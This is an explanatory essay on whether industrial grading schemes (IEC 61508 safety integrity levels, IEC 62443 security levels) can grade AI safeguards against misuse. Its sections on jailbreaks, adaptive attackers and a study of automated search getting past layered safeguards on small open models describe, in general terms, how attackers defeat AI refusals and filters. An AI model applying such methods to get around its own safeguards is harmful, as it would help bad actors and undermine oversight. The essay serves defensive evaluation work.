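# Safety Integrity Levels, Attacker-Graded Security Levels and Thresholds for AI Misuse

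## What are the two kinds of level, and what do they have to do with AI refusals?

Engineers use two scales, safety integrity levels and security levels, to grade the protection of industrial plants such as refineries, power stations and waterworks. Both come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body for electrical and electronic equipment. A safety integrity level indicates how rarely a protective function fails when the plant needs it. A security level indicates how capable an attacker the plant can hold off. Developers of large AI models now face a related problem. Before releasing a model, they have to decide whether its protections against people who want help with weapons or computer break-ins are strong enough. The IEC didn't write either scale for AI models, so it is an open question whether either one fits.

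### One valve and two dangers

An offshore gas platform takes in gas through a riser, a pipe that climbs from the seabed. An emergency shutdown valve on the riser has to close if gas leaks or a fire starts, so that gas from the pipeline does not feed the accident. *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes for Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Kriescher, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which sensors measure conditions such as pressure and temperature, and a small industrial computer processes the readings and signals the valve to close if a shutdown is needed.

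The valve stands open nearly all the time and is typically needed less than once a year. Modern sensors and computers can often detect their own faults, but valves mostly cannot, so a seized valve looks like a healthy one until somebody tries to move it. Shutoff valves also fail most often by sticking in their normal standby position, according to Processing Magazine's *How digital valve positioners can simplify safety life cycle phases*. *Failure of pipeline emergency shut-down valve* (2010), an alert from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a pipeline valve that failed open and left a platform without its primary means of isolation.

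Operators deal with this by testing. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator for offshore safety, collects the results, and its summary for 2025 covers closure tests of riser valves at 70 facilities, with about a dozen tests at each. The average failure rate across facilities was 1.3%, against an industry norm of 1% and a long-run average of 2%. A single platform could not have measured a rate this low from its own dozen tests, since even one failure would come to 8%. The average is useful because Havtil can pool results from many valves that do the same job, and because no attacker is looking for the weak ones.

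An intruder can make a valve stay open even when it is in perfect mechanical order, by preventing the safety controller from sending the command to close. In June and August 2017, attackers used malware now known as TRITON against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, which are the computers that order an emergency shutdown. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the malware gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, and the US government holds a Russian state research institute responsible. The plant escaped largely by luck, because bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly and the facility shut itself down.

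A breakdown and an attack can look the same from the control room. Julian Gutmanis, who responded to the August shutdown, later said that Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, had blamed the June outage on mechanical failure. According to his account in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, this gave the attackers another two months in the network. At a 2019 conference, he called the narrow June investigation a missed chance to prevent the August shutdown (CyberScoop, 2019).

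CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a similar case in Poland, in which an attack stopped a steam turbine at a plant heating the homes of about 50,000 people. Maintenance work was under way that day, and SecurityWeek reports that an engineering error was suspected at first.

We can ask how often the valve will fail to close and who could stop it from closing. Test records help a lot with the first question but hardly at all with the second, which depends on the knowledge, access and money that an attack would take. The 1.3% in Havtil's figures would be the same whether the controllers were well defended or undefended.

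A *safety integrity level* (SIL) limits how often a protective function may fail dangerously. The standard IEC 61508 defines four grades, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and the limit is ten times lower at each step up. The grade applies to the whole function, meaning the sensor, the computer and the valve together.

A *security level* (SL) grades protection by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop. IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, defines levels from SL 0 to SL 4. SL 0 requires no particular protection, and SL 1 covers accidental misuse. The higher levels cover increasingly capable attackers, up to people with extensive resources, specialist knowledge and high motivation at SL 4.

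Real attacks differ greatly in what they require. SecurityWeek reported that in April 2025 hackers held a valve open at a Norwegian dam for about four hours, without endangering the surrounding area. Officials think a weak password let them in, according to the security training institute SANS. If so, the attack required little, but we can't tell from this how much more the intruders could have done against a better defence. A security level is a grade for the defence.

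### Refusals, classifiers and jailbreaks

People give AI models such as Claude or ChatGPT tasks in ordinary language, including some that the developer does not want the model to carry out. In a *refusal*, the model declines such a task, for instance a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Developers train models to refuse mainly by using examples of requests and preferred responses. This training produces a strong tendency to refuse, but no written rule inside the model that an engineer could inspect and sign off. A request that the model refuses in one wording may succeed in another.

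Developers often add a *classifier*, a separate and usually smaller model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. The classifier scores each text by how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category, and the system blocks texts that score above a cutoff chosen by the developer. A lower cutoff stops more harmful requests but also more innocent ones, such as a toxicology student's homework questions.

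*Safeguard* is a broader term than *refusal*. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists safeguards including refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that check a model's reasoning before it answers. The term also covers measures outside the model, such as closing a user's account or limiting who may use a capability.

A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks work for one request and fail for the next. A *universal jailbreak* works across most harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or hacking. FAR.AI applies the term when a method succeeds on more than three quarters of those requests. Other testers may use a different threshold, so two reports of "no universal jailbreak" need not mean the same thing. An attacker who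 finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it for further requests with little extra effort, and can pass it on to people who could never have found it themselves.

Whoever searches for one is usually an *adaptive attacker*, someone who observes how a safeguard responds and changes the attack accordingly. The TRITON group did this. According to the FBI notice, they broke back into a file server after the August shutdown to learn how the plant had responded. Adapting is easier with AI models because every refusal gives the attacker immediate feedback. FAR.AI's headline results assume a low-effort attacker, but it reports that jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model.

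Getting past a safeguard benefits an attacker only if the model's answer is useful. *Uplift* is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, beyond the resources that person already has, such as search engines, textbooks and knowledgeable friends. If a jailbroken model gives only information found in any encyclopedia, the safeguard has failed but the uplift is close to zero.

Uplift could be large in industrial sabotage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses a roundup by the security firm Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations. In the few that reached machinery, the result depended on whether the attacker understood the equipment. One intruder at an Israeli food producer knew enough about refrigeration to destroy the compressors. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants could spread, but its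 makers had not finished the part meant to do the damage. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but few attackers have the engineering experience to know which command will wreck the plant. A model that supplied the missing engineering would give the others considerable uplift.

Evidence that an attacker used a model is weaker than evidence of uplift, though. The same article reports that an unidentified actor breached nine Mexican government entities between December 2025 and February 2026 and relied on Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Determining how much the models added would require knowing what the actor could have done without them.

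### Accident, casual misuse and determined misuse

The people on the other side of a safeguard have different purposes, and it helps to separate three cases.

*Accidental harm* is harm that nobody intends. For example, a parent asks for the dose of a children's medicine and the model gives a wrong figure, or someone asks how to clean a bathroom and the model suggests a mixture that gives off toxic gas. The user is not trying to get around the model's safeguards and would welcome a warning. This case most resembles the sticking valve, because the requests arise from ordinary life and have no connection to the model's weaknesses.

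*Casual misuse* involves a harmful purpose and little effort. The user types the request plainly, perhaps rewords it once or tries a trick from the internet, and gives up if the model keeps refusing. How far they get depends partly on what others have published. FAR.AI found that the building blocks of some working jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, and that a simple search could find such material in about fifteen minutes. A safeguard that stopped casual misuse last year may therefore fail now, even if the model and the average user are the same.

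*Determined misuse* comes from someone who has a harmful purpose and is willing to work for it. The attacker sets aside time and money, may have training in chemistry or security, and learns from each refusal. They will keep trying after a hundred failures if the next attempt might succeed.

Accidents differ from misuse in intention, and casual misuse differs from determined misuse in effort. Both intention and effort are hard to judge from a chat. A farmer, a bored teenager and a poisoner might all ask the same question about a pesticide in the same words. The three cases therefore work better as descriptions of the kinds of user a safeguard has to handle than as labels for individual requests.

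### What "good enough" could mean

Suppose a developer announces that a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The claim could be about a *failure rate*, meaning that the model gives real help with no more than a stated fraction of the harmful requests that reach it. It could be about an *attacker withstood*, meaning that a person with a stated amount of skill, time and money does not get real help. Or it could be about both, for the same requests or for different kinds of request. The question is which of these the claim should mean.

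Neither kind of level can be checked until the developer specifies how it was measured. For a failure rate, this means saying which requests count and where they came from. If the level instead describes an attacker the system can withstand, the developer needs to specify the attacker's starting knowledge, the length of the attempt and what counts as success, which could be a single stray answer or only a method that works repeatedly.

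The two readings can disagree about the same model. Here is an invented pair of statements, both of which a developer could make truthfully:

- Of 100,000 plainly harmful chemistry requests drawn from ordinary use, the model gave real help with 20.
- A contractor with no background in chemistry worked for one week and found a reusable jailbreak, after which the model gave real help with 80 of every 100 such requests.

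The failure rate in the ordinary traffic is 1 in 5,000. For an industrial function that faces a demand less than once a year, that probability of failure would fall in the band for SIL 3, the second-highest grade. The contractor's result suggests that anyone with similar skills and a week to spare could get past the protection.

Both figures can be correct. A person who holds the jailbreak has an 80% chance of getting help instead of 0.02%, which is 4,000 times higher, and the sample of ordinary traffic may not include any such person. The developer could collect another million ordinary requests and measure the 0.02% precisely without learning anything about the 80%. The contractor's report, in turn, is a poor guide to how many of next month's ordinary users will get a dangerous answer. An executive who read the evidence correctly would probably release the model after seeing only the traffic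 figure, but would probably hold it back or restrict its chemistry after seeing only the contractor's report.

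## How does a safety integrity level work, and why does it fail against a searching attacker?

To set a safety integrity level (SIL), engineers decide how often they could tolerate a particular accident and estimate how often it would happen without the protective function. They compare the two figures to work out how often the function may fail, and the SIL is the range that limit falls in.

### From a tolerable accident to a SIL

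IEC 61508 contains two sets of ranges. A *low-demand* function, such as the riser valve, has to act at most once a year. Its measure is the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. *High-demand* or continuous functions, such as a speed limiter on a machine, act more often or all the time. Their measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

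| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each range includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one. The two columns roughly agree for a function that the plant needs once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁵ failures per hour comes to about 0.09 per year, close to the 0.1 at the weak end of SIL 1.

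*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter on what the two standards require, describes a chemical reactor in which the reaction gives off heat. Experience suggests that the temperature will reach a dangerous level about once a year. When it does, a safety function shuts off the inflow of chemicals and opens a vent.

The remaining figures here are invented. Suppose the company will tolerate at most one explosion in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 a year. The reactor also has a bursting disc, a metal membrane that gives way under pressure, which would prevent nine out of ten explosions. With the disc but no safety function, there would be 0.1 explosions a year. The safety function therefore has to cut the frequency by a factor of 500, so it may fail on at most 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002 of demands, which is in the range for SIL 2.

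The engineers then have to show that the equipment can meet it. Suppose the shutoff valve sticks once in 250 years on average and the crew tests it every year. A fault that arises at a random moment between tests goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the valve is stuck for about 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002 of the time. If the crew tested it only every five years, it would be stuck for about 0.01 of the time and would drop to SIL 1. The sensor and the computer can also fail, so in practice the valve would have to be somewhat more reliable than this.

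An intruder could change nearly every number in the example. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* points out that malicious interference could overheat the reactor every day instead of once a year. The function would then no longer belong in the low-demand column, and wear on the reactor might invalidate the whole analysis. An intruder could also block the sensor signals or alter the function. If someone disabled the function and then overheated the reactor, only the bursting disc would be left to prevent an explosion, and the chance of one that day would be one in ten, even though the company's calculation allows one explosion in 5,000 years and contains no arithmetical mistake.

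### Worn parts and faulty designs

The calculation suits *random hardware failures*, which have causes such as wear, corrosion and radiation. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but manufacturers and operators can count how many valves of a type stick in a year. *Systematic faults* come from mistakes in specification, design or maintenance. A program that divides by zero on 29 February will do so on every machine that runs it, including a replacement.

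IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for random failures and addresses systematic faults by requiring a rigorous engineering process. For each SIL, it sets out techniques for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing the system, with more demanding requirements at higher levels. Each device has a *systematic capability* rating, which reflects the quality of its design process, and the lowest rating among the devices limits the SIL of the whole function. The standard also sets minimum requirements for redundancy. A SIL 2 claim therefore requires much more than a failure probability of 0.002.

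Jailbreaks are systematic faults in this sense, because the weakness comes from how the developer trained and assembled the system, and every copy has it. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. But training sets the probabilities, so an input that works half the time for one user will work about half the time for everyone.

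Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that techniques built for random hardware failures do not suit machine learning at all. She says that treating software failures as random is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design problems that cause them. The claim of infeasibility seems slightly too strong, because a fixed program can have a meaningful failure rate if the requests that reach it vary at random. But that rate applies only to those requests, and there is no reason to expect the same rate if someone else chooses them.

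Khlaaf also distinguishes between safety, which protects the world from the system, and security, which protects the system from the world. Misuse of an AI model involves both, since attackers first get past the safeguards and the model then helps them harm other people. She considers safety frameworks better suited to exploring the harms a model may cause. This view is compatible with using a different method to grade how well the safeguards resist attack.

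### What IEC 61508 requires about attackers

The current edition dates from 2010. An industry group expects the third edition in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

The 2010 edition does mention attackers. Clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 1 requires engineers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If an attack is reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends but does not require a security threats analysis. A later clause recommends then analysing vulnerabilities to specify security requirements. Notes to both clauses cite IEC 62443 for guidance. Part 2, which covers hardware, has no clause on security, and the software part only requires the safety manual to give details of any security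 measures the supplier has taken. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve security. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, does require a security risk assessment.

The third edition looks likely to keep this arrangement. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* requires engineers to consider malevolent action during hazard and risk analysis, but sets no further requirements for it. Where an assessment has found a foreseeable cyber risk, the draft calls protective measures essential and refers to other standards for what they should be. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list message about an earlier draft, a participant in the standards work wrote that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left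 out". This is a little harsh given the clause on hazard analysis, but nothing in the draft scope makes the failure probability depend on an attacker.

Other safety documents divide the work in the same way. A functional-safety specification from the OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange between machines, covers no measures against malicious attacks and excludes security from its compliance tests, on the assumption that other mechanisms already provide it. This is reasonable if somebody else does check the security. Attacks are a large part of what an AI refusal has to handle, so leaving them to another document would leave most of the problem unexamined.

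The BSI draft also sorts AI software into three technology classes. It covers class I, and class II under additional requirements. For class III, it applies the idea of a SIL only to the hardware that runs the software.

### About 30,000 tests without a failure

Suppose a developer wants to show that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. If the filter's true failure probability is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.0001, this chance drops below 5% at 29,956 tests, and it drops sooner for a higher *p*. A developer who runs about 30,000 tests without a failure can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000.

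As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free tests needed is 3 divided by the failure probability to be ruled out. If one test fails, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 tests.

Plant engineers mostly calculate a valve's reliability from pooled records of its parts, because a valve needed once a year would take 30,000 years to face 30,000 real demands. A chat filter can process 30,000 requests in an afternoon, so failure rates are tempting for AI developers, who can directly measure what plant engineers usually have to infer.

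The tests count as evidence only if they resemble the real demands. Suppose all the test prompts are in English, but one real request in 50 is in another language and the filter misses half of those. The true failure rate is then at least 1%, a hundred times the claimed limit, and no number of further English tests would reveal it.

Even without attackers, specialists disagree about how to do this for software. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers the subject in Annex D of Part 7. According to *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, there is nearly universal agreement that the annex is not enough, but a lot of disagreement about what to add. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* says the new edition revises the annex's treatment of "proven in use", the practice of offering past service as evidence of reliability.

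### When someone chooses the demands

Suppose a filter fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, and an attacker keeps trying. If we assume for now that the tries are independent draws from the ordinary mix of requests, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. That chance is 1% after 100 tries, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. The number of tests that reassures the developer, 30,000, is also enough tries to give a patient attacker a 95% chance of success. At one try every ten seconds, 10,000 tries take about 28 hours. The developer can slow the attacker down by limiting requests or closing accounts, but neither measure changes the filter's failure rate.

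This still assumes an attacker who learns nothing. Failures usually cluster, and an adaptive attacker can look for the cluster. Suppose there are 100 equally common styles of request, and the filter never fails on 99 of them but fails on one request in 100 in the remaining style. The overall failure probability is again 0.0001, and someone who tries requests at random needs 10,000 tries on average. Now suppose that a single reply shows whether a style is the weak one, perhaps because the refusal is less firm. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find the style and 100 more to get an answer, or about 150 in total. Real clues are less reliable, but the tenfold gain from expertise that FAR.AI found for some models suggests that they exist.

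Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much searching helps an attacker, using 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. With no added safeguards, the model gave a harmful answer to 7% of the requests in their plain form, and to 74% after an automated search had tried several hundred candidate prompts for each request. One safeguard, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, blocked 89% of the plain requests and none of the prompts that the search produced. The search had access to scores inside the model that users of a commercial service don't normally see, so outsiders would probably need more effort. Even so, testing that detector only on plain requests would have given a developer a badly misleading figure.

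After a successful search, the failure probability for the input that worked may also be close to 1, both for the attacker and for anyone who receives a copy. If the filter receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, it lets about 10 through. If a reliable jailbreak then reaches the people behind 1% of those requests, the filter lets about 1,000 through, even though the developer hasn't changed anything.

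Random hardware failures do not spread this way. A valve that seizes on one platform does not affect valves on neighbouring platforms. Copies of a model, however, share their weaknesses, and different products may too. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns in an agency news release that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system with the same weakness.

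### Do several layers multiply?

Because any one safeguard will sometimes fail, a developer might put several in a row. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work through the arithmetic for AI safety methods in general. If ten layers each fail independently with probability 0.1, all ten fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If every layer fails in exactly the same cases, that probability is still 0.1, so having ten layers is no safer than having one.

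Plant engineers call this problem *common cause failure*. Two valves that each fail on 1% of demands would both fail on 0.01% of demands if the failures were independent. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both valves, such as a bad batch of grease, both fail on about 0.1% of demands. The third edition of IEC 61508 introduces requirements on common cause failures, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*.

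For two layers that see the same input, the probability that both fail is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. With two layers that each fail 10% of the time, the result is 1% if *ρ* is 0, 5.5% if it is 0.5 and 10% if it is 1. Engineers can estimate the correlation for valves from experience. With AI safeguards, the correlation depends on which prompts arrive, and an attacker will look for prompts that defeat all the layers at once.

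Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether real safeguards fail together. They used seven safeguards: the detector already mentioned, a second one like it, two filters that examine the surface of the text, a standing instruction that encourages refusal, a method that queries the model on several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote, and a guard model, which is a classifier that checks both prompts and answers. They ran the search three times against each safeguard separately, with the search adapted to that safeguard.

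They then checked whether the same harmful requests got past different safeguards. As a baseline, they ran the search repeatedly against the model with no safeguards, because two safeguards may appear to share a weakness when the model readily answers requests on that subject. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of these baseline runs agreed at 0.620 on average. Agreement between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest value was 0.026 above the baseline average, a small gap given that the three baseline estimates differed from each other by up to 0.094.

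The study thus found no pair of safeguards that clearly shared a weakness beyond what the model and the search already produce. The safeguards were still not independent, because their failures overlapped heavily. About 71% of the overlap disappeared after adjusting for how hard each request was, but the size of the overlap matters more than its source to someone relying on the layers.

The size shows up when the safeguards work together. The authors left out the guard model, which was so effective that it hid the contribution of the rest, and attacked the other six as one system:

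| Six safeguards without the guard model | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Expected if the six separate rates multiplied | about 14% |
| Expected from the requests on which all six had failed separately | 47% |
| Measured when attacked together | 57% |
| Best single safeguard alone | 65% |

The 14% comes from multiplying the rates that Alotaibi and Ahmed report for the six safeguards. It is far too low, partly because each rate includes the same model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times. The more careful estimate of 47% was also too optimistic. The six safeguards together improved on the best single safeguard by about 7 percentage points, and none of the four pairs tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair.

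The guard model alone cut the main search's success rate from 74% to 3%, so a good layer can help a lot. But a second kind of attack got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who reported 3% would have been giving the result for only one attack method.

Layers also block harmless requests from ordinary users. All seven together refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 8 for the model alone, and they refused 398 of a further 400 harmless prompts. Combining the safeguards caused some of these refusals, since 23 of the 83 were for prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own.

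These are small models from 2023 with safeguards that the authors chose and tuned, so the percentages are a poor guide to current commercial systems. The authors repeated the work on Llama-2-7b, which refuses more readily. The baseline on that model was too unstable to compare pairs, but the six layers again did worse than expected, with 6.3% of attempts succeeding against an estimate of 1.3%. Multiplying failure rates for any set of AI safeguards would be unwise until somebody has attacked the whole set.

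### Can a finite set of guardrails ever be enough?

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every adversarial prompt. If so, a mathematical proof can't rule out a successful attack any more than tests can. The article was published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. A *checker* is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and confirms the statement if the proof is valid. The adapted theorem is that for every checker, there is some truth related to the blocked prompts that it can never confirm, whatever proof it receives.

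The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a prompt that the policy blocks. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because adding a harmless preamble to one gives a longer prompt that the policy should also block. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement must be true for some *x*. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one such *x*. A simple program could then go through all prompts and proofs until it found that *x*, and output it. This program needs little more than the number *n* written into it, so for large *n* it is much shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement.

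This version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. Vassilev adds a theorem for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. This theorem assumes far fewer guardrails than possible bad prompts, and that the system has every program that outputs a string up to the maximum length.

The theorem doesn't show that some prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing how short a program could produce it. A system that refuses everything would be useless, but it blocks every harmful prompt with a single rule, so it is a counterexample to the claim that every finite set of rules misses some. If prompts have a maximum length, there are also only finitely many of them, so a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle. Nobody could compile it, and Vassilev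 notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every possible string.

A related result, about programs instead of prompts, has a proof that supports its conclusion more directly. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads a program written by an AI assistant and must decide whether it may run. The gatekeeper can confirm that a program breaks a prohibition by running it until the violation occurs. But no finite set of checkable rules can confirm every program that never breaks the prohibition, because this would require predicting, for every possible computation, whether it ever ends. A time limit makes the question answerable, but checking some programs then takes almost the whole limit.

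In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty was adversarial rather than typical, meaning that a random sample will seldom contain a troublesome case but someone who wants one can construct it. He does not give a probability of harm. He also shows that a gatekeeper can still guarantee that no harmful program is allowed if it is willing to turn away some harmless ones. It can do this with a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, but leaves off some other safe programs.

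The same trade-off applies to prompts. A filter that never answered a poisoner's question about a pesticide would also have to refuse a farmer who asked it in the same words. Developers of a product people want to use will accept some failures instead, whether or not Vassilev's theorem is true.

In the NIST release, Vassilev therefore recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts themselves, update their guardrails against those they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", rather than zero failures.

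This target accounts for repeated attempts better than a failure rate does. When a developer blocks a known jailbreak, the probability of success with that input falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the people who relied on it have to find another or wait for someone else to. The developer can hope to increase the effort needed to find the next one. But one person may make that effort and share the result with thousands. The figure therefore has to be the effort required of the best-equipped attacker who is likely to try and might share the result. A week of skilled work would deter most casual misusers but would hardly hinder a government.

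## How does IEC 62443 grade security by the attacker?

Each security level in IEC 62443 describes an attacker that the system must withstand and lists the security functions that the system must have. The IEC develops the series with the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for control engineers. They wrote it for process plants, and other sectors have since adopted it, including building automation, medical devices and transport.

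### Four attributes of an attacker

The levels describe attackers by their means, resources, skills and motivation. The definitions below, except the one for SL 0, come from *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide by ISAGCA, an industry alliance within the ISA.

| Level | Protection against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 0 | No requirements | – | – | – | – |
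| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional violation | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

SL 3 and SL 4 assume the same means and skills, so only resources and motivation separate them. The definitions do not specify how much money, time or staff counts as "moderate" or "extended", so two engineers who agree on the wording of SL 3 could still have quite different attackers in mind. Suppliers offer their own examples. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, for example, equates low resources with an isolated individual, moderate resources with a group of hackers and extended resources with multidisciplinary teams, and gives a nation state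 as the SL 4 attacker.

"Casual" also has a narrower meaning in SL 1 than in "casual misuse" of an AI model. Schneider Electric describes SL 1 violations as unintentional mistakes. Casual misuse of a model is deliberate, so its closest match is SL 2.

The definitions have hardly changed since Part 3-3, which contains the system requirements for each level, came out in August 2013. The catalogue entry for IEC (2013) still marks that edition as current. In Europe, however, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to the part on components, would change the wording to align it with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The draft describes a level as something that "reduces at minimum the risk" of misuse by an attacker, rather than as "protection against" one. The four attributes and their grades stay the same. The draft dates from February 2026, when it was open for comment,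 so its text may still change.

### From a plant diagram to an achieved level

Engineers first list the plant's equipment, software and connections and make an initial risk assessment. They then sort everything on the list into *zones*, groups of assets with the same security requirements, and *conduits*, the communication channels between zones. Under the basic rules in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017), every piece of hardware and software must belong to a zone or a conduit, and at least one conduit must connect the system to its surroundings.

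On the gas platform, for example, the sensors, controller and valve of the emergency shutdown function could form one zone, the computers that run normal production a second, and the office network a third. A technician's laptop that connects only for maintenance would go in its own zone, because Part 3-2, on risk assessment, calls for temporarily connected devices to be kept separate. Dividing the plant this way also limits how far an intruder can get from any one starting point.

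If the initial assessment shows more risk than the company tolerates, a more detailed assessment follows for each zone and conduit. This sets the *target level* (SL-T), the level that the zone or conduit needs.

Engineers next look for products that can provide the target level. A product's *capability level* (SL-C) is the level it can reach by itself when properly configured and integrated. The *achieved level* (SL-A) is the level the installed system reaches, which engineers measure once the plant is running.

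The capability and achieved levels can easily differ. Suppose the shutdown zone needs SL 2 for logins, and the company buys a controller that can give every user a separate account. If the crew shares one account for convenience, the controller's SL-C stays the same, but the installed system achieves only SL 1 for logins. The company could give everyone an account or use a *compensating countermeasure*, such as a locked control room with a record of who enters. IEC notes that such measures are particularly important for older equipment, which may lack the required functions but stay in service for many years.

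### Why a level is a vector

The standards assign a zone seven levels, one for each *foundational requirement*, rather than the single level described so far. A foundational requirement is a group of related security functions.

| Foundational requirement | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control | Establish which person, program or device is asking for access |
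| 2. Use control | Let each of them do only what they have permission to do, and monitor it |
| 3. System integrity | Prevent unauthorised changes |
| 4. Data confidentiality | Keep information from people who should not see it |
| 5. Restricted data flow | Separate networks and limit unnecessary traffic between them |
| 6. Timely response to events | Report violations, keep evidence and allow prompt action |
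| 7. Resource availability | Keep essential functions going under overload or attack |

A zone's level is therefore a list of seven numbers, called a *vector*. In one of IEC's examples, (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), the zone needs SL 3 for logins, permissions, integrity and availability, SL 2 for data flow, and SL 1 for confidentiality and response.

In a shutdown system, for example, the numbers might differ because an intruder who changes the controller's program could prevent the valve from closing, whereas one who reads the gas pressure learns little of use. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, adds that encrypting all the data in a safety system may complicate testing and maintenance. A high level everywhere could therefore make the plant harder to keep safe as well as more expensive. Access control can conflict with safety in a similar way, so the standards say it must not stop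 essential functions from operating. A forgotten password, for instance, should not prevent an operator from shutting down a burning plant.

Levels 1 to 4 give 4⁷ = 16,384 possible vectors, or 5⁷ = 78,125 if SL 0 is included. One vector is higher than another only if it is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one, so many pairs can't be ranked. For example, a zone at (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) has better protection against unauthorised changes than one at (2,2,2,2,2,2,2), but worse protection against eavesdropping.

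### What meeting a level proves

A system meets a level by fulfilling the requirements on the list for that level, either directly or through compensating countermeasures. The CENELEC draft shows what this means for human logins to a component:

- SL-C 1 requires the component to identify and authenticate users, who may share an account.
- SL-C 2 requires it to identify each person individually.
- SL-C 3 adds multifactor authentication, such as a password together with a one-time code.
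- SL-C 4 adds nothing further.

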